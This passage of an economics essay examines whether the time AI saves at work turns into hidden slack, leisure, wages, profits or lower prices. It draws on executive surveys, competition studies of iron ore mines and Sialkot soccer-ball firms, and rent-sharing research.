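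The average reported productivity gain was 0.29%, but this figure is approximate because executives chose from five categories. The researchers counted any gain below 5% as 2.5% and any larger one as 7.5%. If a firm had gained 0.5%, its gain would be counted as either zero or 2.5%, depending on which answer the executive chose.

Low use makes a small gain believable. The executives used AI for 1.5 hours a week on average, close to the 1.8 hours that American employees reported. To save two hours a week, or 5% of a 40-hour week, an employee who used AI for 1.8 hours would have to do 2.1 hours' worth of ordinary work in each of those hours. If she did 1.5 hours' worth, she would save 0.9 hours, a little over 2% of her week. Hours of use don't limit the gain in this way when agents work in the background.

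However, the question about sales per employee does not measure saved time. If staff took all the time they saved as leisure on the job, an executive who answered "no effect" would be right. The answers show that little gain had reached sales per employee by the end of 2025, but not whether any further gain was hidden, absorbed or never there. Bunn, one of the Bank of England economists on the project, cautions in a slide presentation that answers about AI depend on who in the firm is asked.

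The same executives expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4% over the next three years, lift output by 0.8% and cut employment by 0.7%. American executives expected the largest productivity gain, at 2.3%, and German and Australian executives the smallest, at 0.9%. Even so, 60% of all the executives expected no effect on productivity. American employees expected AI to raise productivity by 0.9% and employment in their firms by 0.5%.

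Yotzov and colleagues plan to repeat the surveys twice a year. In July 2026, the American members of the team wrote in *How Much Are Firms Spending on AI* (Barrero, Bloom and colleagues, 2026) that an update with more central banks would follow soon. British figures have already appeared in the Bank of England's *Monetary Policy Report* (2026), published on 5 November. Firms in the Bank's regular survey estimate that AI has raised productivity by about 0.5% over three years, according to the technology adviser Carl Heaton in *Half a per cent in three years* (2026). British executives had put the gain below 0.3% in the previous winter's survey. Firms now expect gains of about 0.9 percentage points a year for the next three years, or around 2.7% in total, up from 1.9% before. If the two sets of questions are comparable, the reported gain nearly doubled within a year but remained small.

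The Bank attributes most of the recent rise in British productivity to causes other than AI. In 2022 and 2023, when hiring was hard, many firms kept spare staff as slack to insure against a shortage of workers, and they have since stopped doing so. Higher minimum wages and payroll taxes have also reduced lower-paid employment. Releasing spare staff raises output per worker just as releasing hours saved by AI would, so a rise in productivity during these years is weak evidence about AI unless researchers can tell the two apart.

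American finance chiefs give a somewhat more favourable account. *AI, productivity, and work* (Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues) surveyed 734 senior finance executives, asking how much AI had changed labour productivity and, separately, how much it had changed revenue and employment. The revenue and employment answers implied a productivity gain of about 0.6% in 2025, and executives' forecasts implied about 1.8% for 2026. The executives consistently reported larger gains when asked directly about productivity. For example, a finance chief might believe that AI had made her staff 3% more productive, but that it had raised revenue by 0.5% and cut employment by 0.1%, which implies a gain of 0.6%.

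Baslandze and colleagues think the gap probably reflects quality improvements that are not yet reflected in revenue and output that takes time to appear, as with the J-curve. Slack would produce the same gap. A finance chief whose team completes the monthly accounts in half the time may report a large gain, even though the team stays the same size and spends the saved time on leisure or extra reports.

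Other answers in the survey give the J-curve mixed support. Subscriptions, services and training made up 65% of AI spending at smaller firms and 54% at large ones, and the rest went to items such as hardware and the firms' own software. Training is the sort of investment the J-curve requires, but a subscription on its own changes little about how a firm works. Most firms either had not yet started reorganizing in earnest or did not expect to need to. Executives also linked the productivity gains mainly to better products and to reaching customers more effectively, and less to cutting costs. Such gains may not save any time, as when a better-targeted advertisement raises sales, so the question of who keeps the saved time may not apply to some of AI's effect on productivity.

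### Telling a small gain from a hidden one

Several of these findings fit the view that AI has saved little time just as well as the view that workers keep the saved time or managers use it up.

| Finding | If little time was saved | If slack took the time |
|---|---|---|
| Danish pay and recorded hours did not change | Firms had nothing to share or cut | Staff kept the same paid hours and used them differently |
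| Nine in ten executives saw no productivity effect | There was no gain to see | The gain never reached sales |
| Finance executives perceived larger gains than revenue and staffing implied | Staff overestimated their savings, or the results take time to appear | Staff saved the time but did not turn it into sales |
| Danish users took on checking and compliance tasks | AI's output needs the checking | Managers order more checking than the work needs |

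The 2.8% estimate supports the sceptics, especially since people tend to overstate what AI saves them, and workers had less reason to hide savings from a statistics office than from their own managers. But the AI assistant that Dillon and colleagues tested saved its users about two hours a week on email. That figure came from software records, so users' overestimates cannot explain it. It is 5% of a 40-hour week, more than the average Danish user reported for all tasks together. If output did not rise in that case, something other than a lack of time savings would have to explain it.

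A rush of work would help distinguish the two explanations. If a department has hidden 5% of its hours, it should be able to handle 5% more orders for a few weeks without overtime. If the hours went to checking drafts or were never free, the same orders would require overtime or produce a backlog. Tax offices, retailers and accountancy practices all face predictable peaks and already have the records to test this. They could compare overtime per order in the same peak before and after teams adopted AI, ideally across teams that adopted it at different times. The comparison would not reveal hours that managers had filled with reports, unless they suspended the reports during the peak.

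The Danish records could test the J-curve once company accounts for 2024 and later are available. Humlum and Vestergaard know which workplaces encouraged chatbots and trained staff in 2024. If reorganization was holding back a real gain, firms with more of those workplaces should later show faster growth in value added per hour than similar firms. If they don't, either the investment was wasted or something else used up the time saved.

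## Whether competition removes slack, and how fast

If firms are letting the hours AI saves turn into slack, competition could reduce that slack by driving wasteful firms out of business or by pushing managers at surviving firms to cut waste. Economists have reached opposite conclusions about how managers respond to competition.

### Three models of a manager under pressure

In Oliver Hart's 1983 model, owners run some firms in an industry and hired managers run the others. Costs fall across the industry, but the owners of the manager-run firms can't see it. A hired manager has to reach a profit target and gains nothing by beating it. Suppose her target is $5 a unit, the price is $100 and each unit costs $95 to make. AI then makes it possible to produce a unit for $90. If the price stays at $100, she can keep costs at $95 and still reach her target, so all of the saving becomes slack. But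 firms run by their owners expand to earn the extra profit, which pushes the price down. If it falls to $97, she has to cut costs to $92, which leaves only $2 of slack.

In 1988 David Scharfstein showed that competition can instead increase slack if the manager always wants more money, which is a more realistic assumption. The owners can then pay her for extra effort, and they base the offer on how much that effort earns them. If she could cut unit costs by $1 and the firm sells 100,000 units, her effort is worth $100,000. If rivals have taken 40,000 of those sales, it is worth only $60,000. The owners may then offer a smaller bonus, and she may try less hard.

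In Klaus Schmidt's 1997 model, competition makes bankruptcy more likely, so a manager who would lose her job works harder to prevent it. But competition also reduces profits, which can make her effort less valuable to the owners. In one of Schmidt's examples, effort rises as the first rivals enter a monopolist's market, then falls once competition becomes too intense. On this reasoning, competition should remove the most slack in a firm that is at risk of bankruptcy but still sells enough to make cost savings worthwhile.

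### Iron ore after the Brazilians arrived

For nearly a century, mines near the Great Lakes faced almost no foreign competition in supplying the region's steelmakers, because shipping foreign ore there was so expensive. In the early 1980s, steel production in Europe and the United States collapsed, ore prices in Europe fell, and Brazilian producers began offering ore in Chicago at more than 20% below the local price. In *What Determines Productivity?*, Schmitz (2005) studied how American and Canadian mines responded. Output per hour in Minnesota's main type of mine had hardly changed in the 1970s, but it was 55% above its 1980 level by 1984 and about 120% above by 1987.

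Most of the gain came from changes in work rules. Machine operators had not been allowed to do even simple repairs, and union contracts divided repair workers into nearly 30 job classifications, so a machine could stand idle while its operator waited for a worker in the right classification. The mines' own studies found that allowing five operators to set up and help repair their machines reduced the number of repair workers needed by two. At the largest Minnesota mine, repair staff fell from about half of all employees to a quarter, while total employment halved and output returned to its earlier level.

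Schmitz also checked whether average productivity had risen only because the worst mines had closed. In Minnesota, closures explained at most 7% of the productivity gain in any year, and improvements within the mines that stayed open explained at least 73%. Mines in Australia and Brazil, which faced little new competition, became only slightly more productive over the decade. One Australian mine did change its work rules after new managers took over, so a foreign threat was not the only thing that could lead to such changes.

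The threat to the mines was unusually severe. A quarter of Minnesota's mines were mothballed, and the owners of the rest were considering closing them for good. American steelmakers also suffered in the 1980s and adopted much more new technology than the mines did, but their output per hour rose by only 63%, compared with 103% for American iron ore. Schmitz's explanation is that nobody doubted the steel industry would survive in some form, which fits Schmidt's bankruptcy effect.

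Competition between local mines had not been enough to remove slack. When the steelmaker Inland opened a mine in Minnesota in the late 1970s, it accepted essentially the same union contract and local taxes as the older mines, so it had little room to undercut them. A start-up that copies an established firm's job descriptions and approval procedures could also have little room to undercut that firm, even with the latest AI tools.

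It is less clear why the mines had not changed the rules earlier. *Mining Surplus* (Greenwood and Weiss, 2013) starts its model of the episode from how the companies and the unions divided surplus profits before the Brazilians arrived. Schmitz points out that the rules also idled expensive machinery, which benefited nobody, so they would not be fully explained by miners taking part of their share as idle time. He suggests that the two sides may have disagreed about how to divide the money from changing the rules, or doubted that the other would keep its word. The claims handler who stays silent about her ten spare hours has the same doubt about her insurer. During the crisis, the mines and the union introduced profit-sharing, which gave miners some reason to cooperate.

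Closures might matter more in industries other than iron ore. Backus (2020), in *Why Is Productivity Correlated with Competition?*, studied American ready-mix concrete plants, which are more productive where they face more competition. If competition only removed weak plants, the least productive would be missing from competitive markets, and the best would be about equally productive everywhere. Backus found no sign that competitive markets weeded out more weak plants or moved more sales to strong ones. Productivity seemed to respond directly to competition. Better management is one possible reason, but plants in larger markets might also specialize more, which could raise productivity without reducing slack.

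### What managers do when the pressure eases

Between 1985 and 1991, 30 American states passed laws that made hostile takeovers harder. A buyer who acquired a large stake without the board's approval had to wait three to five years before merging with the company or selling its assets, which many buyers needed to do to repay their loans. Each law applied to firms incorporated in that state, wherever their factories were. Bertrand and Mullainathan (2003), in *Enjoying the Quiet Life?*, could therefore compare factories in the same state whose parent companies were incorporated in different states.

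After a law passed, production workers' wages at the affected companies rose by about 1% and white-collar wages by about 4%. The companies closed fewer old factories, opened fewer new ones, and did not grow overall. Their factories fell more than one percentile in their industry's productivity ranking. Bertrand and Mullainathan conclude that the average manager uses freedom from pressure more to avoid difficult decisions, such as closing a factory, than to expand the company.

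The one exception, which matters more for office work, was that employment in head offices and other support offices rose by roughly a tenth. The estimate is imprecise and comes from censuses held only every five years, but it matches the prediction of Williamson's model, in which managers like having staff.

Giroud and Mueller (2009), in *Does Corporate Governance Matter in Competitive Industries?*, asked whether competition could make up for the takeover threat that anti-takeover laws had removed. They measured competition by summing the squares of firms' market shares, so an industry with four equal firms scores 0.25 and a monopoly scores 1. Across all industries, the laws reduced annual operating profit, which averaged about 7.4% of assets, by 0.6 percentage points. Profit fell by 1.5 points in the most concentrated fifth of industries and by 0.1 in the least concentrated fifth. Wages,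 input costs and overheads rose only in the less competitive industries.

This is fairly direct evidence that competition limits slack. But legal scholars have since questioned how much protection the laws added, because many boards could already block a hostile bid in other ways. If they are right, something else must explain part of the difference.

### A better way to cut pentagons

Competition is less effective at removing slack when the people in charge don't know about it. In an experiment with 17 Indian textile firms, reported by Nicholas Bloom and colleagues in 2013, consultants spent months helping randomly chosen factories adopt standard practices such as recording defects and organizing stocks of yarn. Productivity at those factories rose by 17% in the first year. The researchers concluded that the firms had not adopted the practices earlier mainly because they did not know about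 them or did not believe they would be profitable. Competitors had not driven out the badly run firms, partly because owners trusted only family members to run new factories, which limited how far a good firm could expand. When researchers returned nine years later, the factories had dropped about half of the practices they had adopted.

*Organizational Barriers to Technology Adoption* (Atkin, Chaudhry and colleagues, 2017) describes an experiment in Pakistan that shows how workers can keep an owner uninformed. The city of Sialkot makes about 30 million soccer balls a year and exports almost all of them to markets that appear quite competitive. Cutters use a metal die to stamp the balls' hexagonal and pentagonal panels out of sheets of artificial leather. Pentagons don't fit together neatly, so cutting them wasted 20–24% of each sheet. The researchers designed a die that arranged the pentagons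 more tightly, so that a cutter could get at least 272 from a sheet instead of about 250. It cut total costs by about 1%, in an industry with profit margins of about 8%. The median saving would be $413 a month, and the median firm would recover its costs in 43 days even if it had to pay for the die and every related change.

In May 2012 the researchers gave the die to 35 randomly chosen firms and showed their cutters how to use it. Fifteen months later, only five had used it to make more than 1,000 balls. The researchers asked 18 of the firms why they hadn't adopted it, and ten said the main reason was their cutters' unwillingness.

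More than 90% of the firms paid cutters by the piece, and the new die was slower. In tests, cutting a sheet took 2 minutes 52 seconds instead of the usual 2 minutes 15. Because pentagons take up about a third of cutting time, a cutter's hourly earnings would fall by around 8%, while the owner kept the whole saving on material. Cutters' wages are a small part of the cost of making a ball, so compensating them would have added less than 0.1% to that cost. Only one firm reported changing its pay because of the die. One of the city's largest firms, which paid a monthly salary plus a bonus, adopted the die without being given one and eventually bought 40.

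One owner told the researchers that the new die yielded only two to four extra pentagons a sheet. His cutter privately told them that he could get 10 to 12 extra, then repeated the lower figure when the owner walked in.

Owners listen to cutters' advice on dies even though they know that cutters have an interest in the answer. A cutter will recommend a die that makes him faster and warn against one that is slow and useless, and in both cases his advice is good for the firm. It is bad only when a die is slower but saves material, so an owner who expects few such dies may do well to trust his cutter.

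In September 2013 the researchers divided the 31 firms still in business into two groups and reminded both about the die. In one group, they also offered one cutter $150 and one printer $120 at each firm, about a month's pay each, for showing the owner that they could use the new die or print its panels well. Of the 13 firms in this group that had not yet adopted the die, five did so within six months. None of the 13 comparable firms in the other group did, though one adopted it later. The samples are tiny, but no other way of dividing the firms would have produced a larger gap in the first few months.

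Their result supports paying workers to reveal a better method, and one of the researchers told Columbia Business School's *Soccernomics* that its lesson applies outside emerging markets. But the result does not show that a $150 bonus would get workers to reveal AI savings. The soccer-ball firms gained leather, which the cutter had never been able to keep. When the insurer learns that a claim takes 15 minutes, it gains the claims handler's free time, so she needs more than $5,200 to speak up.

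Office workers will probably also resist different changes than piece-rate cutters do. In 1994, firms in Sialkot adopted another die, which cut two pentagons at once and so let cutters earn more per hour. All 14 owners who remembered how long it took said they had adopted it within six months, and 23 of 24 reported no resistance. An AI tool that shortens a salaried worker's day also benefits the person using it, so she may adopt it without encouragement. She has less reason to welcome changes that take up her time and benefit the firm, such as recording how she uses AI or teaching colleagues her prompts. A firm whose staff readily adopted AI may therefore still struggle to get their help reorganizing work.

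### How many years slack took to fall

| Case | Response | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Minnesota iron ore, facing closure | 55% more output per hour | 2–4 years |
| The same mines | About 120% more output per hour | 5–7 years |
| Sialkot, faster die of 1994 | All 14 owners who remembered had adopted it | 6 months |
| Sialkot, waste-saving die | 5 of 35 firms adopted it | 15 months |
| Sialkot, waste-saving die with payments to workers | 5 of 13 remaining firms adopted it | 6 months |
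| American steelmakers, new coke ovens and annealing lines | Half of major firms adopted them | More than 10 years |

The range for iron ore depends on whether the crisis began in 1980, when output started to fall, or in 1982, when European ore prices did. Slack can also grow quickly. In the takeover study, most of the fall in productivity appeared within a year after a law passed.

These cases suggest that a firm whose survival is in doubt might remove about half of its slack within four years and most of it within seven. Those years start when a rival can seriously undercut the firm, which may be long after AI arrives. In Sialkot, the new die saved 1% of costs and margins were about 8%, so a firm could ignore it and stay profitable. By that standard, AI has put little pressure on the average firm so far. Even if British firms get the productivity gain of around 2.7% they expect over the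 next three years, and wages are 60% of costs, a firm that missed the gain would have costs only about 1.6% higher than a rival that achieved it. In Chicago, by contrast, the Brazilians had undercut the local mines by more than 20%.

AI could speed up or slow down the removal of slack. The hours an analyst saves may be harder to find than the miners' work rules, because no document lists them, whereas any manager could read the work rules in a contract. But a manager with good monitoring software might find spare hours in days, while a mine owner had to negotiate with a union for months. The historical range seems reasonable for firms in serious danger, but there is little reason to expect firms with comfortable margins to move as fast.

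### Jobs with little or no competition

Not every employer faces the threat of bankruptcy or takeover. In the United States, governments employ about 15% of payroll workers and non-profits roughly another 8%, so close to a quarter of jobs are in organizations with no owners seeking a profit.

It is harder to say how many of the remaining jobs face strong competition. Giroud and Mueller divided companies into three groups by how concentrated their industries were. News of the takeover laws lowered share prices significantly in the middle and most concentrated groups, by 0.44% and 0.67%, but not in the least concentrated one. If a third of business employment is in industries like those in the least concentrated group, about a quarter of all American jobs face competition strong enough to keep managers in check. This estimate is rough because their main measure of concentration counts only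 listed companies and treats the country as one market, so it misses the local competition a family restaurant faces and the local monopoly of a town's only hospital. If two thirds of business jobs faced strong competition, about half of all jobs would.

A monopolist that saves time with AI can share some of the gain with its staff to avoid conflict, as the protected manufacturers did. If a regulator sets its prices, lowering the permitted price each year can push the firm to cut costs. But if the regulator resets that price whenever it learns that costs have fallen, the firm has the same reason as a piece-rate worker to hide what it can do.

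Governments can apply similar pressure through budgets. A finance ministry might cut a department's budget by 2% a year and leave its managers to find the savings. If the department has spare hours, it can deliver the same service with fewer staff. Otherwise the service gets worse, and the ministry will notice only if it measures things like waiting times and errors.

Public organizations do have one advantage over private firms, which may have no buyer for extra output. A benefits office with a backlog always has another case to process. If its caseworkers want to clear the backlog and their managers let them, the time AI saves can benefit the public even without competition. The gain may not appear in productivity statistics, though, because statisticians often value public services at what they cost to provide.

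### New firms built around AI agents

A new firm can assign most of its routine work to AI agents from the first day. If such firms undercut their older rivals' prices by 20%, they could force those rivals to cut slack in office work, much as competition from Brazilian iron ore pushed U.S. and Canadian producers to become more productive in the 1980s.

New firms built around AI agents would probably need many years to replace the older firms by themselves. American firms less than a year old employ only about 2% of private-sector workers. Even if every new firm were built around AI agents, and growth among the survivors made up for the failures, these firms would employ about 10% of private-sector workers after five years. If each of their workers produced twice as much as a worker elsewhere, they would account for about 18% of output. Older firms could respond to the threat well before they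 are replaced, since an established insurer might reorganize after losing only a few large customers. In iron ore, the threat alone was enough to make the existing mines improve, and they then pushed the Brazilian producers back out of the region.

Anysphere, which makes the AI coding tool Cursor, reached annualized revenue of $100 million in early 2025 with a few dozen employees. Enthusiasts often cite such high revenue per employee, but Anysphere sold a new kind of product, so its growth does not show that a small firm can do an older firm's work with fewer people. It also relied on AI models bought from other companies.

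Such purchases can make revenue per employee misleading. Suppose a start-up earns $1 million per employee and spends 70% of it on AI models and other purchases, while an older rival earns $400,000 per employee and spends 25%. Value added is $300,000 per employee at both firms, so their labour productivity is equal if their employees work the same hours. The start-up has moved much of the work to its suppliers, who may or may not do it more cheaply.

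Better evidence of replacement would be new firms taking sales from older ones in an existing market, such as bookkeeping or insurance claims, while charging lower prices and using fewer total hours of work, including their suppliers' hours. The executive surveys cover only surviving firms' own sales and staff, so they miss firms that closed because an AI-based rival took their customers. Tax and company registers record both closures and new firms, so researchers could use them to repeat Schmitz's calculation for office work, separating gains within surviving firms from gains due to entry and exit.

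## How the gain is divided among wages, profits and prices

When a firm turns saved hours into extra sales or a smaller payroll, it has more money to divide. Workers can bargain for some of it, owners can keep some, and competition may force the firm to pass some to customers through lower prices.

### The bargaining formula

Economists usually describe rent-sharing with a simple formula:

wage = outside option + bargaining share × surplus per worker

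A worker's outside option is what she could get elsewhere, from another employer or from unemployment benefits. The surplus is the value she adds at this firm minus her outside option. Her bargaining share is the fraction of the surplus she receives, from 0 to 1.

Suppose a worker adds $100,000 of value a year and could earn $60,000 elsewhere. If her bargaining share is 25%, she earns $70,000 and the firm keeps $30,000 before equipment costs. AI then raises the value she adds by 5%.

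| Case | Value added | Outside option | Wage | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | $100,000 | $60,000 | $70,000 | $30,000 |
| Only this firm gains from AI | $105,000 | $60,000 | $71,250 | $33,750 |
| Other employers gain too and pay 5% more | $105,000 | $63,000 | $73,500 | $31,500 |
| Other employers need fewer people like her | $105,000 | $55,000 | $67,500 | $37,500 |

If only her firm gains, her pay rises by 1.8% and its profit by 12.5%. If AI makes workers like her more valuable everywhere, her pay rises by the full 5%. If it makes them easier to do without, her pay falls even though she produces more. Studies of rent-sharing mostly measure the first case, in which one firm gains and the labour market around it stays the same, so they provide little evidence on what happens to wages when every firm adopts the same tool.

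### What workers received from earlier innovations

A firm's pay and profits can rise together for reasons unrelated to bargaining, such as a boom that makes staff scarce. Researchers therefore look for events that enriched particular firms. *The Creation and Capture of Rents* (Van Reenen, 1996) combined a count of major innovations in Britain between 1945 and 1983 with firms' accounts and share prices. Innovating firms paid higher average wages. A 1% rise in quasi-rents, which correspond roughly to the surplus in the formula, raised wages by about 0.29%. Wages also tended to be lower at firms whose rivals had innovated, presumably because they had less surplus to share.

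Patent decisions allow a cleaner comparison. *Who Profits from Patents?* (Kline, Petkova and colleagues, 2019) used tax records to follow American firms applying for their first patent, half of which had 17 workers or fewer. It compared firms whose applications the patent office initially allowed with firms whose applications it initially rejected. Before the decision, the two groups looked similar within the same technology and year. When the patent was likely to be valuable, an initial allowance raised the firm's surplus (wages plus profit before interest, tax and depreciation) by about $12,400 per employee per year. Earnings per employee rose by about $3,700, so workers received roughly 30 cents of each extra dollar of surplus.

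Workers did not share the gain equally. People who had worked at the firm since the year of the patent application gained about $7,800 a year, or 11%, and captured about 61 cents per dollar of surplus. The gains went mainly to men, company officers and the better-paid half of the staff, while starting pay for new hires did not change. Kline and colleagues' explanation is that firms pay experienced staff more to keep them, because replacing one costs, by their estimate, about a year of a new hire's earnings. The groups whose pay rose most also became the most likely to stay. If AI helps newcomers learn a job faster, experienced staff will be cheaper to replace and may get a smaller share.

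Most studies find that less of the gain reaches pay. In *Firms and Labor Market Inequality*, Card, Cardoso and colleagues (2018) reviewed research that matches workers to their firms and found elasticities of 0.05 to 0.15, meaning that a 10% rise in value added per worker raises wages by 0.5% to 1.5%. At those elasticities, a 5% rise in value added would raise the pay of the worker on $70,000 in the example by $175 to $525. The patent study's elasticity of 0.35 would raise that worker's pay by about $1,225. Van Reenen's elasticity of 0.29 would raise it by about $2,500, because it applies to the surplus, which grows by 12.5% when value added grows by 5%.

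Part of the gap may come from method. When Kline and colleagues ignored the patent decisions and compared pay with surplus directly, their estimates fell towards the usual range. Value added varies from year to year for reasons that don't affect pay, such as a single large order, and this would lower the estimates from simple comparisons.

The share of gains that goes to wages may also have shrunk over time. Bell, Bukowski and Machin (2024), in *The Decline in Rent Sharing*, studied the 300 largest listed British companies over 35 years, using the stock market's response to their patenting to isolate changes in rents. Wages responded significantly less to these changes after 2000 than in the 1980s and 1990s, and industry data for the United States and the euro area also showed a decline. According to *The end of rent sharing in the UK* (2026), a blog post about the research, the central estimate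 fell from around 25% before 1999 to below 10% afterwards for value added, and from 7% to below 1% for profits. Neither later figure was distinguishable from zero. The small share of gains that reached the pay of Danish chatbot users is consistent with this decline.

AI probably leaves less rent to share than a patent does, because a patent stops rivals from copying an invention for years, whereas a rival can subscribe to the same AI model right away. The rent may also be divided differently than in the patent study. *The Innovation Premium to Soft Skills in Low-Skilled Occupations* (Aghion, Bergeaud and colleagues, 2019) found that firms in Britain that do more research and development pay higher wages on average, including in low-skilled occupations, although these firms may also hire more capable people.

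### Free time as part of the worker's share

These studies all measure money, so they miss any gain that workers take as an easier job. In the firm of 100 people, each person saved two hours a week and used 0.8 hours of that for leisure at work and 0.3 hours for extra output. Over a 50-week year, that is 40 hours of leisure and 15 hours of extra output per person.

If those people resemble the worker in the example, each person's 15 hours add about $800 of value. With a 25% bargaining share, a worker receives $200 of that in pay and the firm keeps $600. But if she values a free hour at work at $20, as the claims handler did, her 40 hours of leisure are worth another $800 to her, so she gains $1,000 and the firm $600. Someone who looked only at pay would conclude that workers got a quarter of the gain, when they got more than 60% of it.

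The bargaining share also affects whether she gives up the leisure. If she worked those 40 hours and customers bought the result, she would add about $2,000 of value and receive $500. She values the free time at $800, so she would keep it, although she and the firm together would be $1,200 better off if she worked. She would need a share of at least 40% to change her mind, or about 57% if she pays 30% tax on a raise, because leisure at her desk is untaxed. A firm that shares little of its extra profit may therefore have more slack, and cutting the share further to raise profits could reduce output.

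Workers with little power to bargain over pay can also benefit from slack. New hires in the patent study got no wage gains, but a new analyst whose manager can't tell how long a report takes can keep as much free time as a senior one. Among American workers, the link between AI and longer hours was weaker where employers competed for staff, which suggests that some people use their bargaining power to protect their time.

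### When easier work lowers both pay and profit

A worker who gains from AI by taking less care can leave the firm worse off than it was without AI. Fahn, Li and Sun (2026) model this in *Toward a Bad Job Economy*, where AI reduces the effort needed for passable work more than for careful work. The firm can see whether the result is good but not how much care went into it. It can withhold payment for a bad result but can't fine the worker.

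Consider a report that is worth $80 to the firm if it is right and nothing if it is wrong. Careful work always gets it right and costs the worker effort that she values at $20. Careless work costs her $10 and gets it right 60% of the time. She has no other way to earn anything, so her outside option is zero. If the firm pays w for a correct report and nothing for a wrong one, she takes care only if

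w − 20 ≥ 0.6w − 10.

The lowest payment that satisfies this is $25. The firm keeps $55, and the worker earns a rent of $5 after the cost of her effort. The firm could instead accept careless work for a flat $10, but it would then keep $38 on average (0.6 × 80 − 10), so it prefers to pay for care.

AI then cuts the effort cost of careful work from $20 to $16 and of careless work from $10 to $2. If the firm keeps paying $25 for a correct report, the worker earns $9 after effort by taking care and $13 by being careless. She stops taking care and is $8 better off than before AI, while the firm's average profit falls to $33. This is rent-sharing through an easier job rather than a raise.

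The gap between the two effort costs has grown from $10 to $14, so the firm would have to pay $35 (14 ÷ 0.4) to make care worthwhile again, which would leave it $45. Careless work for a flat $2 now leaves $46, so the firm switches to a job that asks for less care. Its profit falls from $55 to $46 and the worker's rent from $5 to nothing. The combined value of the work, after her effort, falls from $60 to $46. AI would have raised it to $64 if she had gone on taking care.

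The firm and the worker would both be better off if nobody had used AI. But as long as her pay hasn't changed, the worker gains by using it, and the firm can't easily stop her from using a chatbot on her own phone. Fahn and colleagues cite a 2025 survey in which only about 40% of firms had bought subscriptions to AI models, while staff at more than 90% of firms used personal AI tools.

The result depends heavily on what the worker could get elsewhere, as these cases with the same effort costs show.

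| Outside option | Period | Work the firm chooses | Pay | Profit | Worker's rent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | Before AI | Careful | $25 | $55 | $5 |
| $0 | After AI | Careless | $2 | $46 | $0 |
| $2 | Before AI | Careful | $25 | $55 | $3 |
| $2 | After AI | Careful | $35 | $45 | $17 |
| $20 | Before AI | Careful | $40 | $40 | $0 |
| $20 | After AI | Careful | $36 | $44 | $0 |

If the worker's outside option is $2, the firm would have to pay $4 even for careless work, which would leave it $44. It therefore keeps the careful job, although its profit falls by $10 to $45. The worker's rent rises by $14, of which $4 is the effort that AI saves on careful work and $10 comes out of the firm's profit. If her outside option is $20, the firm already has to pay enough to make care worthwhile, so it captures the entire $4 saving in effort by lowering pay.

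A worker's outside option also depends on what other firms do. In a second version of the model, unemployed workers search for vacancies. When many firms switch to careless jobs, the other jobs available to a worker get worse, and firms may also post fewer of them. In the table, if the worker's outside option fell from $2 to below $1, her own firm would switch too. Fahn and colleagues conclude that unemployment benefits and stronger worker bargaining can help keep careful jobs viable, whereas the usual argument for such policies is that they give workers a larger share of a fixed total.

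The assumption about effort costs is the weakest point. It draws on studies of AI tools that helped people reach an acceptable standard quickly but did less for the best work. Newer agents can test a program or check a report against its sources, so careful work takes less effort too. If AI cut the worker's cost of careful work to $6 and of careless work to $2, the firm would need to pay only $10 to get careful work. Its profit would rise to $70, and the worker would have a rent of $4. AI could also make careless work more reliable. If careful work cost the worker $16, and careless work cost $2 and succeeded 90% of the time, the firm would choose careless work and earn $70, while the worker's rent would still disappear.

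*Toward a Bad Job Economy* presents a theory but no employment data. Its sharpest prediction is that pay falls from $25 to $2, which is unlikely for people already in a job because employers seldom cut salaries. A more plausible sign would be firms advertising new positions with less discretion and less performance pay. The model also implies that pay differences among people in the same job shrink.

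### Gains that go to customers

Competition can pass the gain to customers. Fahn and colleagues expect an early adopter to profit from better quality until rivals copy it. After that, customers benefit from the higher quality, while each firm still has to pay its staff enough that they work carefully.

When AI makes a product abundant, its price can fall so far that revenue per employee doesn't rise. An advertising agency with ten employees might make 1,000 ads a year and sell them for $1,500 each, or $150,000 of revenue per employee. With AI it makes 2,000, but its rivals also double their output, and the price drops to $750. Revenue per employee is still $150,000. The employees may have worked just as hard as before and hidden none of the gain, but neither they nor the owners have any more money.

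In an interview reported by Lichtenberg (2026) in the Fortune article *Fed study*, the economist Serdar Ozkan suggested that falling prices could keep gains from AI out of the productivity figures. He is right about figures based on revenue, but official statistics try to correct for price changes. If statisticians recorded that the price of an ad had halved, they would count an agency with unchanged revenue as having doubled its output. They would miss the gain if they couldn't compare the new ads with the old ones, a common difficulty with custom work. Some of the gain may also not exist, because if companies mostly use ads to win customers from one another, they may sell no more with twice as many ads.

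### What executives tell investors

Ozkan's remark accompanied *AI and Productivity: What Firms Are Saying on Earnings Calls* (Ozkan, Kalyani and Sullivan, 2026), a study published by the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis. The researchers searched about 490,000 transcripts of earnings calls, in which executives discuss results with investors, for words such as "productive" and "efficiency". The calls came from 5,198 listed American firms between 2000 and 2025. The researchers then used a small language model to discard sentences that were irrelevant in context, which left about 911,000. For each of these, the model recorded whether the speaker mentioned AI and whether the change in productivity was past, present or expected.

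The share of these sentences that mentioned AI was close to zero before ChatGPT and reached roughly 15% by the end of 2025. About 95% of the AI sentences referred to future gains, but about three quarters of the other sentences also referred to the future. Executives described productivity as rising in 95% of the AI sentences and 75% of the others.

Executives have good reason to tell investors about a gain that has already raised profits, so the scarcity of such statements suggests that few firms had one by the end of 2025. Like the executive surveys, this scarcity is weaker evidence about time saved, because hours that staff spend on leisure do not show up in financial results. Executives whose firms had to lower their prices would not present that as an AI success either.

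Official productivity figures were weak too. Ozkan and colleagues cite an estimate that total factor productivity grew only 0.07% in the year to the first quarter of 2026. This measure compares output with labour and capital combined, and the estimate adjusts for how intensively firms used both. Firms that spoke positively about AI invested more, but much of that investment came from the largest technology companies building data centres.

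### Seven technology companies and the other 493

The same companies stand out in their profits. In October 2026, *No Signs of AI Payoff Outside the Tech Sector*, from the asset manager Apollo Global Management, argued that AI had brought "zero financial payoff" to American companies outside technology. In it, Torsten Slok, Apollo's chief economist, compared Nvidia, Tesla, Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet, Apple and Meta with the other 493 companies in the S&P 500. Inflation-adjusted revenue per worker and profit margins were rising at the seven and flat at the rest, according to TechSpot's *The AI boom is happening at seven companies* (2026). Radar Digital's *Apollo economist questions AI's financial return in companies* (2026) put margins at nearly 30% for the seven and close to 10% for the others.

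In June, Apollo (2026) reported that revenue per employee was falling at smaller listed companies. In August, *The Buyers of AI Are Still Waiting for the Payoff* (Slok, 2026) broke down margins by sector. Margins were stuck near 6% at makers of consumer staples and had halved in health care since 2015. The health care decline began long before chatbots, so AI's effect on margins is hard to separate from other causes. Fortune (2026) reported in July that Slok attributed the delayed payoff outside technology to regulation, data protection and the work of fitting AI into existing procedures. The Goldman Sachs economist Jan Hatzius expects AI investment to eventually raise productivity and profits.

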